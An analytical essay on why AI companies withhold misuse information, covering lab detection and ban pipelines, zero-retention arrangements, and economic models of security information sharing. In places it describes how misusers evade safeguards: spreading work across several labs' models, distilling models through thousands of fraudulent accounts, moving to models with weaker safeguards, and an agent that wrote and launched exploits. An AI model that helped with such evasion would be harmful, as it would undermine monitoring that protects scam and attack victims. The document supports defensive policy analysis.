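# Commercial secrecy about AI usage and the sharing of misuse information

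## What do AI companies know about misuse, and why is one company's view not enough?

Companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, mostly sell them as a service. The model runs on servers owned by the company or a cloud provider, and customers either type into an app or write software that sends requests through a programming interface (an API). Whoever runs the servers can keep records, called usage data, of who uses the model, how much, and for what. Some of these records show people misusing the models to write phishing messages, break into networks, run fake social media accounts and defraud strangers.

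AI companies look for misuse, stop some of it, and learn how it works in the process. Much of what they learn stays inside each company. One explanation is commercial secrecy, since a detailed description of a company's abusers also reveals something about its customers and its place in the market. Other explanations are antitrust law, user privacy and the fear of helping attackers. To weigh these explanations, we need to know what information a company has to share and how much it would help others.

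### From a flag to a ban

A company sees users' prompts, the model's answers and any files that users upload. It also sees account details, such as an email address, a payment card, and the network address and timing of requests. The prompts, answers and files alone can reveal a lot. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators who wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, asked for comments in the voice of ordinary Americans, and used VPNs (services that hide where a connection comes from) because OpenAI does not offer its models in China. They also uploaded a report on their own objectives and on how to escape detection by social media platforms. OpenAI concluded that they probably worked in a social media team at a private Chinese firm with provincial governments as clients. In a second campaign, OpenAI could not establish which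 institution the operators belonged to.

Account details can show that many apparent customers are really one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. The accounts' owners hid their identities with residential proxies (which make traffic appear to come from private homes), throwaway email addresses and virtual payment cards. Their purpose was adversarial distillation, or training a model on the outputs of another company's model against that company's terms.

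OpenAI first looks for misuse with software. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers (models that sort content into harmless and suspect), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of files already on a list. When one of these tools flags something, a trained reviewer reads the conversation in context and looks at the account's behaviour over time, because a flag alone may not show the user's intent. The reviewer may dismiss the flag or pass the case on for closer review. If the reviewer finds a violation that calls for a ban, OpenAI disables the account, may ban the user's other accounts, and tries to stop that person from opening new ones. OpenAI investigates a few cases further, and notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people.

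Users can appeal a ban. Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025 and 1,700 reversals, about one in thirty. This rate is a weak guide to how often the bans were right, because an innocent user may switch to another service instead, and a fraudster loses nothing by appealing.

Checks on single conversations miss misuse that is visible only across many of them. *Building safeguards for Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes one remedy, in which a model summarizes each interaction and then analyzes the summaries together. This can expose an influence operation whose individual posts all look ordinary. Human investigators also compare unusual spikes in an account's activity with normal use, and check their findings against outside reports and discussions on hacker forums. In March 2025 Anthropic called this team a safety net for harms that its standard detection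 misses. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) presents a monitor that follows many accounts in real time and finds misuse that an attacker has spread across them, which a monitor limited to one conversation misses.

### What the company does not see

All of this assumes that the requests reach the company's servers. But anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run the model on their own machine, in which case the developer receives no prompts and has no account to close. OpenAI remarked that China's strategy for covert online operations favours running Chinese open-weight models locally, and that it could not tell why the operators it caught had used ChatGPT. So the operations that a lab catches are unlikely to be representative of all such operations.

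Strict privacy terms create another gap in what a company knows about misuse. Customers with sensitive records, such as banks and hospitals, may buy access under zero data retention, where the provider promises to keep no prompts or answers after processing a request. Automated checks still run on each request. But OpenAI acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions.

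Anthropic first withdrew the promise for its strongest models. From 9 June 2026 it kept their prompts and outputs for 30 days, explaining in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that its software can detect espionage and extortion campaigns only by looking across many requests. Many customers in regulated industries found this hard to accept. In September Anthropic announced a different arrangement in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can keep the records in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Automated monitors analyse a rolling window of traffic and send alerts to the customer, and no Anthropic employee needs to look at the traffic. The system reached public beta in November. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, the alerts contain neither prompts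 nor responses, and the cloud provider runs the safeguards on Amazon's Bedrock service and Google's cloud. OpenAI has previewed a similar design, in which its staff learn only the category and severity of an alert.

When customers choose terms that prevent an AI company's staff from reading their data, they know more about an incident than the company does. The company also cannot share that data with a rival.

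Even a lab that can read every request may not know who is making it. Anthropic found that Moonshot, the Chinese lab behind the Kimi models, had silently forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic had the prompts, but the people who wrote them thought they were talking to Kimi. Labs also usually can't see what happens to an answer after they send it. A lab may have the text of a scam message while a bank has the record of the payment. OpenAI reports in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that threat actors typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different AI models at different stages of their work.

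### Five kinds of misuse information

What a company does learn comes in several forms, and they differ a great deal in who could use them.

| Kind | What it contains | Who could act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators | Technical traces of a particular bad actor: account details, network addresses, web domains, file fingerprints | Account-security teams at other AI companies, web hosts, app stores, payment firms |
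| Techniques | How a form of misuse works, apart from any one user | Teams that build safeguards at other labs, security researchers, likely targets |
| Case accounts | The story of one operation: its probable authors, its victims, its tools | Police, governments, social media platforms, journalists |
| Rates and counts | How many flags, bans, appeals or reports to authorities | Regulators, legislators, researchers |
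| Breakdowns by customer type | Where misuse concentrates, by sector, country, customer size or product | Regulators, industry bodies in the affected sector |

Indicators, such as lists of banned accounts, go out of date faster than descriptions of attackers' techniques. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool, and any list of the old accounts lost most of its value that day. Anthropic also took 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 and matched their behaviour to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that security teams already use. Defenders can look up those methods and check their own systems without knowing who was behind the accounts.

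The 832 bans include only those that Anthropic had enough detail to analyse, so nobody can calculate a rate of cyber misuse from them. Even a complete count can be hard to interpret. Anthropic sent 5,005 pieces of content to the US clearing house for child exploitation reports in the second half of 2025, and a higher figure next time could mean more abuse or better detection.

A breakdown by customer type would show things that the other four do not, such as whether fraud comes mainly through consumer apps or business accounts. It also comes closest to describing the company's customer mix, meaning how its users and revenue divide by sector, country, size and product.

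### A fraud group and three companies

Suppose a fraud group uses company A's model to write affectionate messages to strangers and steer them towards a fake investment. A's classifiers flag some of the messages, an investigator connects forty accounts through a shared payment pattern, and A bans them all. The group then opens accounts at company B with new email addresses and cards, so B has no record of its history. Having learned from the ban, the group also divides the work. It uses B's model to keep up friendly conversation in the voice of an invented person, and company C's model to make that person's photographs. To B, the activity looks like an ordinary companion app, while C sees requests for portraits. The victims send their money through a website that none of the three companies can observe.

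A could share the group's old network addresses and card details, but these would help only if the group carelessly reused one. A description of the technique would help B more, because B could check which of its companion apps follow the script that A had seen. An account of the case would give C a reason to pay attention to the portraits. A's overall fraud rate, or the share of its fraud that comes from small business customers, would not help B or C find anybody.

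Anthropic describes a network of more than 20 dating apps in which Claude spoke for invented people, in roughly 2.36 million messages over two weeks. The operators also mixed gig workers in among the fake profiles, and a small model from another lab suggested replies for them to send. An image-editing model produced the avatars. The operators' instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception. Anthropic still uncovered the scheme, so one company's view can be enough to discover an operation. It could not shut down the whole operation, because other labs supplied the other models. Anthropic shared its findings with those labs and gave Apple and Google the details that concerned their app stores.

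The move from A to B also has parallels. Zhipu, another Chinese lab, gave up trying to distil cyber skills from Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. Its staff turned to an older Claude model and another US lab's leading model, specifically because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that an influence operation, probably Russian, returned and used ChatGPT to write video prompts that seemed meant for other models. These cases all come from the labs' own investigators, who can report the connections they found but can't count the ones they missed.

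Academic work suggests that the misuse a single company misses could matter. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, showed that people can get harmful results from a combination of models far more often than from any one of them, even when each model is safe by itself. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) explains that the harm may appear only when all the records are read together, while a monitor can read only the records its deployer controls. A monitor that reads across accounts eases this problem within one company, but detecting misuse spread across two companies would require them to share information.

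### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is a non-profit industry body. *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), by the FMF's executive director, lists its six members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The members share safety and security information privately under a voluntary agreement they signed in March 2025.

The Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) tries to distinguish three activities that people confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It is usually voluntary, runs in several directions and depends on trust. A's warning to B and C would be an example. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a public authority after an event that meets set criteria, and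 the law usually requires it. If the fraud group had used A's model to break into a hospital network, such a law might require A to tell the government, but that would not by itself inform B. Incident response is containing the harm and recovering from it, as when A's staff close the accounts, cancel stolen access keys and call in outside investigators.

A ban on one fraud group may well fall below any legal reporting threshold. The Forum argues that voluntary sharing suits such lesser events, and early warnings in general, better than mandatory notices do. It also warns against rules that make taking part in a sharing scheme trigger a duty to report, because companies would then hold back. The Forum's members would bear those duties, which is a reason to read the warning with some care. But it is plausible, because a company lawyer who knows that any shared observation may trigger a legal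 deadline will advise sharing fewer of them.

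## Why would a company keep its misuse data to itself?

A company's lawyers may advise it not to share misuse data because they worry about reporting deadlines. Its sales department may also want the data kept private, because some misuse figures would let a competitor estimate how many customers the company has and how fast it is growing, and occasionally identify those customers.

### What a rival could work out

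In an invented example, company A announces that it banned 50,000 accounts last quarter, which was 0.02 per cent of its accounts. Dividing 50,000 by 0.0002 gives 250 million, so A has revealed how many accounts it has.

Even if A leaves out the rate, Company B can still guess it from the share of its own accounts that it bans for fraud. B might estimate that A's rate is between 0.01 and 0.04 per cent. A would have 500 million accounts at the lower rate and 125 million at the higher. That range is too wide to help B much, and B could probably get a better estimate from app-download figures.

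Growth is easier to estimate, because the unknown ban rate cancels out if it stays the same. If A bans 50,000 accounts in one quarter and 60,000 in the next at the same rate, it has grown by 20 per cent. But if A improved its detection and the rate rose from 0.02 to 0.024 per cent, the same two counts would mean no growth. A single large operation can also distort the comparison. The nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would make up nearly half of the increase in this example.

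Misuse data broken down by sector and country can reveal a company's customers to its competitors. Suppose company A publishes a quarterly count of the requests its filters flagged among business customers, and one row of the table reads "insurance, Portugal, one customer, 12,000 flagged requests". If only one Portuguese insurer has issued a press release about its new AI assistant, A's competitor B can infer whose model that insurer uses. If B's own filters flag about one request in a thousand, B can also guess that the insurer sends around 12 million requests a quarter. B's salespeople then have most of what they need to prepare an offer, and they can bring up the insurer's misuse problem when they make it.

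If a company leaves one sector blank in a table of usage in Portugal but publishes the total and the figures for every other sector, a reader can find the missing figure by subtraction. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives a small example: if 70 of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29 show medium, the missing one must be high. Statistical techniques can make such subtraction harder. Anthropic also says its data releases must avoid exposing an identifiable organisation's non-public activity, which it calls a matter of commercial confidentiality rather than personal privacy.

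So A has good reason to fear publishing a detailed breakdown, and less reason to fear publishing a bare count, especially if it already announces its user numbers when they are flattering. The arithmetic hardly applies to indicators and techniques. A description of a romance-scam script would help B most against the fraud group, and B would learn nothing about A's size from it.

### Customers, reputation, contracts and investors

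Companies worry about poaching, as in the case of the Portuguese insurer, even when they share data with a supposedly neutral body. In January 2003 a company called Next Generation Software Services cut its ties with CERT, a US government-sponsored centre for reporting security flaws, claiming that CERT had passed the company's reports to third parties, including potential competitors. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) uses the episode to show that firms bear costs when they share.

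A company that investigates misuse more thoroughly may also look worse if it publishes its findings. Suppose that 1,000 scam groups use A's model and 1,000 use B's (invented numbers again). A's investigators find 600 of them and B's find 200. If both companies publish their counts, A appears to have three times as many scammers as B, although it has better safeguards. The companies could also publish estimates of the total, but nobody knows the true number.

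Older evidence from computer security suggests that firms do keep embarrassing incidents quiet. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) cites a 2002 trade survey in which about 48 per cent of respondents said that their company notified nobody after a security incident. Fewer than 10 per cent notified an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), a body through which firms in one sector exchange threat information. The paper also cites evidence that some breaches significantly reduce a company's market value. But unlike a breach, a ban shows that a company's defences worked, at least eventually, so the penalty for publishing ban figures may be smaller than for admitting a breach.

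Anthropic writes that unflattering findings about how people use Claude are research results rather than a privacy harm. It partly acted on this in a 2026 pilot, in which three outside research groups received summaries of Claude conversations and Anthropic released most of the categories that showed people breaking its rules.

The pilot covered only consumer accounts, however, and Anthropic's own published studies have a similar gap. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool behind them, which groups similar conversations together. The paper's results leave out all business customers, including everyone who uses the API. The stated reason is that the research was about individual use, but the public still learns nothing from these studies about the customers whose identities would interest a competitor most.

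Contracts may be part of the reason. Business customers buy on different terms from consumers. The Stack reported, for example, that when Anthropic began training its models on consumer conversations unless users opted out, the change did not apply to customers under its commercial terms. Business contracts commonly require the supplier to keep the customer's information confidential. If a fraud group works through a business customer's app, A can warn that customer, but the contract may prevent A from telling B which app it was.

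AI companies raise money largely on their growth, and investors could use misuse data to check it. Suppose A has advertised growth of 30 per cent, and an analyst estimates 20 per cent from its ban counts. The analyst may be wrong, but A would have to explain publicly why its ban rate fell, which could sound like weaker enforcement.

### What economic models predict

Economists have studied when competitors share information that would help them all. Banks are the classic case, because a bank that exchanges records about borrowers protects itself against bad loans but also helps its competitors find good customers.

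*Information Sharing in Credit Markets* (Pagano and Jappelli, 1993) models lenders that each know the borrowers in their own area but not people who have just moved there. A newcomer's previous bank knows whether that person repays. If the banks exchange records, each can lend to the reliable newcomers and avoid the others, and defaults fall. Lenders gain more from the exchange when borrowers move often and differ widely, and when the market is large. Fear of new competitors reduces their incentive to share.

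Banned users resemble these newcomers, and they can move between AI companies in minutes, which should make AI companies keener than banks to exchange records. But two of the model's assumptions fit AI badly. A bank that lends to a bad borrower loses its own money, whereas an AI company that sells a subscription to a fraudster gets paid and the victims bear the loss. Banks also deal with people who have a stable legal identity, while a banned user can return with a new email address and card. In a later survey under the same title, Jappelli and Pagano (2000) explain that sharing default records disciplines borrowers, who know that one default will damage their reputation with every lender, but a fraudster who discards identities has no reputation to lose.

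Their survey also distinguishes "black" information, meaning defaults and late payments, from "white" information, such as a borrower's income, line of business and total debt. Some lenders exchange only black information. AI companies could similarly share information about banned accounts and techniques without totals or breakdowns, which would remove much of the danger in the Portuguese example.

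Lenders still resist credit-reporting reform. PERC (2014), a US research organisation that studies credit reporting, attributes their growing opposition to banks' fear of losing market share. It also cites research linking weaker competition in banking to a lower likelihood of voluntary information sharing. If the same pattern holds in AI, which has only a handful of leading firms, those firms may be less likely to share misuse data voluntarily.

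Gordon and colleagues show that sharing can break down even when no firm fears losing customers. In their model, two firms each spend money on security to reduce the chance of a breach. If a firm shares, part of its spending also protects the other firm, at no loss to itself. Each firm chooses its spending to minimize the total of that spending and its expected loss from a breach.

In the simplest version of the model, a dollar's worth of shared security replaces a dollar of a firm's own spending. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each firm would spend 10 on its own and a firm that shares passes on half the value of its spending.

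| Who shares | Firm 1 spends | Firm 2 spends |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Only firm 2 | 5 | 10 |

Both firms are equally secure in all three rows. When both share, each spends 6.7 and receives protection worth 3.3 from the other, for a total of 10. But firm 1 can spend less if it stops sharing while firm 2 continues. Firm 2 then has to spend the full 10, half of which still benefits firm 1, so firm 1 needs to spend only 5. Firm 2 has the same incentive to stop sharing. Gordon and colleagues prove that if firms choose freely how much to share, the only equilibrium is that neither shares anything.

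They assume that neither firm profits when the other suffers a breach, and they note that such profits would be a further reason not to share. So free riding, in which each firm relies on the other's work and contributes none of its own, is enough by itself to keep firms from sharing. Anyone who argues that commercial secrecy explains AI companies' silence has to rule out free riding.

In the model, the firm that fails to protect itself bears the loss. This is true of AI companies when someone distils their AI models, but mostly untrue when someone uses those AI models to defraud a stranger. If scams cost an AI company little, it will spend little on finding them and place little value on what other companies know about them. We should then expect AI companies to cooperate more readily against distillation than against scams. Firms in the model also choose how much to share only once, whereas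 real companies deal with each other repeatedly and can exclude a member that uses others' information without sharing its own. Credit bureaus enforce honest reporting in this way.

The threat of exclusion from a sharing group deters a company from withholding data only if the other members would notice. Gordon and colleagues expect members of groups that share security information to have trouble checking whether the others report truthfully. An AI company could meet a formal duty to share by sending lists of accounts that fraudsters abandoned weeks ago.

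Gal-Or and Ghose's model again includes competition for customers, with two firms selling similar products. The firms first choose how much to invest in security and how much security information to share, then set their prices. A firm that shares risks "leakage costs", because news of its security problems may get out and drive customers away, some of them to its rival. But sharing may also reassure customers that the industry is dealing with the problem, and so raise demand for both products.

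The firms share misuse data only if that reassurance increases demand, and even then they never share all of it. They share more when they are larger and when customers can switch between their products more easily, contrary to the intuition that fierce competition causes secrecy. When a firm shares, its rival's position improves and the rival raises its prices, which lets the firm that shared charge more too.

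Gal-Or and Ghose had security vendors in mind, among others. A bank that buys a firewall wants its maker to hear about new attacks. It is much less clear whether someone choosing a chatbot for homework help cares if its maker warns competitors about scammers. Large business customers might care, particularly about attacks that could reach their own data. For most misuse, sharing information probably adds almost no demand, in which case the model predicts that companies won't share it.

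Gal-Or and Ghose also consider security costs that rise with sales. If information from firm A lowers firm B's cost per sale, B can cut its prices, so A has a reason to share less. This version of the model may fit AI companies better than the main one, because they run safeguards on every request. A cheaper way to detect misuse helps a competitor commercially as well as with safety.

### Reasons that have nothing to do with rivals

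Conversations with AI models often contain medical, financial and business details, and users did not expect the company's competitors to read them. Tamkin and colleagues report that even inside Anthropic, only a small number of authorized staff can see safety investigation results that link to individual accounts.

Some of the people at risk are innocent. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés, ordinary programming questions about networks, and the combat statistics of monsters in *Dungeons & Dragons*. If A sent its flags to B without reviewing them, a job seeker could lose access to two services over a résumé. This is a good reason to share only confirmed cases, but not to withhold descriptions of misuse techniques, which need not mention any user.

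A company may keep some misuse data to itself because the information would help attackers. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that the company altered or removed only the categories that described how people got around its safeguards, as opposed to what they were trying to do. These made up between 1.8 and 3.3 per cent of the categories it reviewed in each of the three studies, and between 3 and 4.3 per cent of the conversations. Anthropic gave the other misuse categories to the researchers and then published them. If these proportions are typical, the risk of helping attackers justifies withholding only a small part of what a company knows.

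That risk is also much lower when a company tells another company's security team privately, though private channels can leak. Gal-Or and Ghose describe how a hacker intercepted documents from CERT and posted the details of a serious flaw in Sun Microsystems software to a public mailing list.

Companies may also fear legal liability. The risk AI companies mention most is antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. A written warning to another company could also be used in court as evidence that the sender knew about a danger before it caused harm. Gal-Or and Ghose record similar worries from the early 2000s, when firms feared that they could be held liable for information they had shared in good faith and that anything they told the government might become public under the Freedom of Information Act.

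### What companies and their staff say

Few companies or employees have said directly that they withhold data to protect their customer mix or market position. The clearest statement comes from Tamkin and colleagues, nearly all of them at Anthropic at the time, in their paper on Clio, the company's tool for analyzing usage. They write that AI companies face competitive pressure not to release usage data, even when release would serve the public, because "such data could reveal information about their user bases to competitors". They also list privacy, the strain on human reviewers and the volume of conversations as obstacles. In its post introducing Clio to a general audience, Anthropic stresses privacy.

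The statement deserves some weight because a company gains nothing by admitting such a motive. But it is about usage data in general, and does not show that anyone at Anthropic ever held back a warning about a scam for fear of revealing who its customers are.

Companies are more open about their commercial motives for withholding training data than for withholding misuse data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that they usually limit what they disclose about training data, and accepts competitive advantage, intellectual property and security as legitimate reasons. The Frontier Model Forum names competitive disadvantage as one of three fears that reduce the sharing of misuse information, along with regulatory penalties and legal liability. It does not say which matters most to its members.

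The main public explanation is antitrust law. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have for years suggested that antitrust concerns hinder cooperation on security. Employees speaking off the record often cite their companies' cautious lawyers. The article calls antitrust a central factor but says competitive pressures and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. Its authors helped develop a proposal for an antitrust exemption, so they have a stake in that explanation.

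Helen Toner, who leads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, gave a similar account in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). She reported that AI companies already share some information about distillation and other threats, but people told her privately that legal departments advised them to limit this sharing.

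These accounts agree, and there is no reason to think the lawyers' caution is invented. But legal caution is also the most convenient explanation for the companies, since it lets them blame the law and supports a request for an exemption. Companies would be embarrassed to admit a commercial motive, so the lack of public admissions is weak evidence of how common that motive is.

### Toner's argument about intellectual property

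Toner testified on 22 April 2026 at a hearing about Chinese theft of American technology. Toner called for better protection of trade secrets, but argued that companies must not use intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information that could help governments and the public understand and reduce risks.

Toner argues that the most important trade secrets in AI barely overlap with what outsiders most need to know. The secrets are the trained models, the methods for building them, the training data and the designs of specialized chips. Outsiders most need information such as the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, the goals that companies train their models to pursue, why a company considers its precautions sufficient, and how far AI is automating AI research. Toner accepts that it would be a mistake to force companies to disclose information that damages their competitiveness.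 Toner suggests that a company could publish some material, give the government what bears on national security, and let an independent auditor inspect the rest on its premises under a confidentiality agreement.

Toner adds that commercially sensitive information is never perfectly safe, because spies can already steal it from the companies. Disclosure should therefore be judged by how much risk it adds.

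The argument works well for misuse techniques, because describing how a fraud group writes its scripts reveals nothing about how anyone trained the model. Toner does not put these techniques on the second list, but elsewhere in the testimony names detected patterns of misuse as something companies could usefully give to the government and each other. The argument works less well for customer breakdowns. Toner does not list a company's customers among its trade secrets, because the hearing was about how companies build AI, not whom they sell it to. A lab could accept all of the testimony and still refuse to publish the Portuguese row. Giving the data to a confidential auditor, an option Toner raises, would meet that objection better than publication.

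### What would tell the reasons apart

One way to test these reasons is to look at whom a company is willing to tell about misuse. The table shows what we would expect if each reason were the only one.

| Reason for silence | Competitors, in private | Government, in confidence | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing customers or market position | Techniques, but no breakdowns | Everything | Techniques, but no breakdowns |
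| Antitrust | Little | Everything | Nearly everything |
| Helping attackers | Everything | Everything | All but the ways around safeguards |
| User privacy | Only what identifies nobody | Only what the law allows | Only what identifies nobody |
| Creating evidence for lawsuits | Little | Little | Little |

Antitrust concerns can explain why one lab's staff are reluctant to call another's, but not why companies leave gaps in what they publish. Antitrust law mainly covers dealings between competitors, so a company that publishes its own misuse figures runs little risk. If the public never sees misuse broken down by type of business customer, the more likely reasons are customer confidentiality, contracts, reputation, or the lack of any requirement to publish the breakdown. The cost of the analysis is not a convincing excuse. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of running their tool on 100,000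 conversations at $48.81, although Anthropic found that reviewing results for outside researchers was slow and took a lot of staff time.

A three-year-old breakdown of customers is of little use to a rival's sales team, so a company that feared only losing customers to rivals could publish it. Other reasons for secrecy last longer, since old conversations remain private and an old lawsuit may still be running. If companies refuse to release even outdated, aggregated breakdowns, fear of competitors is probably not the main reason.

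An antitrust exemption from Congress would help show why companies withhold misuse data. If they exchanged much more after it passed, their lawyers' caution was the real obstacle. If little changed, free riding and commercial secrecy would become more likely explanations. It would still be hard to tell those two apart, because a company that expects to receive warnings without giving any behaves much like one that is protecting its customers.

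Internal records could show whether a company withholds misuse data for legal, privacy or commercial reasons. At some point a safety team presumably asked for permission to warn a competitor about a particular group and someone refused. Knowing whether the legal department, the privacy team or the head of sales refused would help a great deal.

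## What do AI companies tell the public and regulators, and what do they leave out?

People outside an AI company can't read the emails in which a lawyer or a sales manager refuses to share a warning, but they can read what the company publishes and the laws that set out what it must tell governments. The gaps in both are some evidence of why companies withhold the rest.

### Threat reports

Since early 2024, OpenAI has published threat reports, which describe misuse that the company found and stopped. In 2026 it moved towards shorter reports. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, from February, has eight case studies, mostly about scams and covert influence operations. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation*, from July, covers a single Cambodian network, which OpenAI began to investigate after a tip from WhatsApp. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, from August,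 covers one group of accounts, and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October, covers two operations, one Russian and one Iranian.

Anthropic saves its misuse cases for longer reports. The latest came out on 10 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, and covers seven kinds of harm over about eight months. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) appeared on 16 November, after earlier editions in February and May.

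Google draws on its own model's records and on the work of Mandiant, a firm it owns that organisations hire after they are hacked. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who planned a mass attack through a flaw that the software's maker did not know about. Google is confident that an AI model helped them find the flaw, but does not believe the model was Gemini.

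Microsoft sells security software as well as AI, and mostly writes about attackers in general. Its annual *Digital Defense Report* covers attacks on its customers whether or not the attackers used AI.

| Kind of information | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators | Names of front organisations | Network addresses, web domains, Telegram groups, malware names | Malware names, pieces of code | Network addresses and file fingerprints, in posts on particular attacks |
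| Techniques | How operators fitted ChatGPT into their work | Workflows, stage by stage | Workflows, and one attacker's prompt word for word | Attack methods, mostly without AI |
| Case accounts | One to eight per report | At least six cyber groups, plus cases in six other areas | State groups by name, victims by sector or country | State groups by name |
| Rates and counts | Number of accounts in some campaigns | Figures for each case, with total bans on a separate page | Accounts "disabled", with no number | Attacks and blocked sign-ups |
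| Breakdowns by customer type | None | None | None | Attacked customers by country and sector |

In October 2025 Microsoft reported that about 25 per cent of the customers affected by cyber threats in the first half of that year were in the United States. It also ranked sectors, with government and information technology at about 17 per cent each. So a large company can publish a breakdown by customer type without obvious damage to its business. But a similar breakdown from an AI company would be more embarrassing for the company and its customers, because it would count customers whose accounts criminals had used rather than customers whom criminals had attacked.

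The three AI developers tell the public a lot about attackers. Anthropic describes an espionage group in the Chinese city of Changsha that included two computing undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a job in offensive cyber operations at a security company. It also gives the aliases of a French-speaking thief and the web domain, modelled on that of the French national police, where the thief sold stolen card details. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) names the fake research centre that the Russian operators ran in Latin America, whose local staff apparently worked in good faith.

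Company reports usually identify victims only by type. Anthropic mentions an airline, an energy company and a government technology authority in North Africa. Its September report gives even less detail about its own customers, who appear mainly as victims of theft. Criminals stole their API keys, the passwords that let software use a model, and used the customers' accounts to run attacks. One group used a stolen key for about three weeks, and a hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Anthropic stresses that the thieves always took the keys from customers' systems and never broke into its own. It does not name these customers, and readers can't tell which industries lose the most keys, which would be useful for any company that buys AI to know.

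Anthropic does name Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, Chinese companies that it accuses of abusing its service by distilling its models. They are competitors, so naming them loses Anthropic no sales and supports its argument for stronger protection. Anthropic therefore seems to decide case by case, rather than withhold all customers' names on principle. Here, both commercial interest and the public interest favoured disclosure.

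The reports are also a poor guide to how common each kind of misuse is. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel, so a common but unremarkable scam may never appear. Anthropic writes in *Threat Intelligence* that it shares what it has learned with governments, partners and the public "when relevant", which leaves the choice to Anthropic.

In its November report, Google described an exposed server on which a system called exploit_agent compared web applications before and after a security patch, identified what the patch had fixed, then wrote and launched an attack. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). Google did not disclose how many organisations the operator had successfully attacked (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues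 warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). It may not know, since it found the server rather than the victims. The system was connected to several leading AI models, so more than one company probably had part of the evidence in its records.

Public reports help rivals, but slowly. In July 2026 Microsoft described how attackers hijacked hotel Wi-Fi to infect guests' devices. In September Anthropic described a Russian espionage group that used the same method and had built much of its operation with Claude. Microsoft had seen how the malware arrived and Anthropic had seen the operators at work, but readers had to wait two months to put the two accounts together. Some of the activity in Anthropic's report dates from December 2025, so many of the network addresses it listed were probably useless by the time it was published.

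Information about techniques stays useful for longer. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who had ChatGPT write code to log in to several social media platforms, extract usernames, and tidy links for their spreadsheets. Another AI company could look for that combination of tasks among its own users.

### What ban counts leave out

Anthropic reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. There were 52,000 appeals in the same period, so fewer than 4 per cent of bans led to an appeal. Anthropic also publishes half-yearly figures on government requests for user data. But it does not break down the bans by reason, country or product, or say how many accounts it had in total.

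Those 1.45 million bans could include fraudsters, spammers, children below the minimum age and people in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The public knows a fair amount about the 832 accounts in Anthropic's study of malicious cyber activity, which were banned over a whole year. Even if all 832 had been banned in that half-year, they would make up less than 0.06 per cent of the total, and the public knows almost nothing about the rest.

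More detailed figures can mislead too. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) highlights that 67.3 per cent of the 832 accounts used AI to build offensive tools such as malware. The figure covers only accounts that Anthropic had caught. It may be high because malware writers are common among cybercriminals who use Claude, or because malware is easier to detect than an ordinary-looking request for a list of a bank's employees.

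A rise in Anthropic's half-yearly total also need not mean that more people misused its model, because one campaign can use many accounts. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to one campaign to distil its models. A campaign of that size would add 1 per cent to Anthropic's total, and an automated sign-up scheme could add far more.

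Child exploitation reports are also hard to interpret. OpenAI sent 947 reports to the US clearing house in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, nearly eighty times as many. ChatGPT's user numbers grew severalfold over that period, so user growth explains only a small part of the rise.

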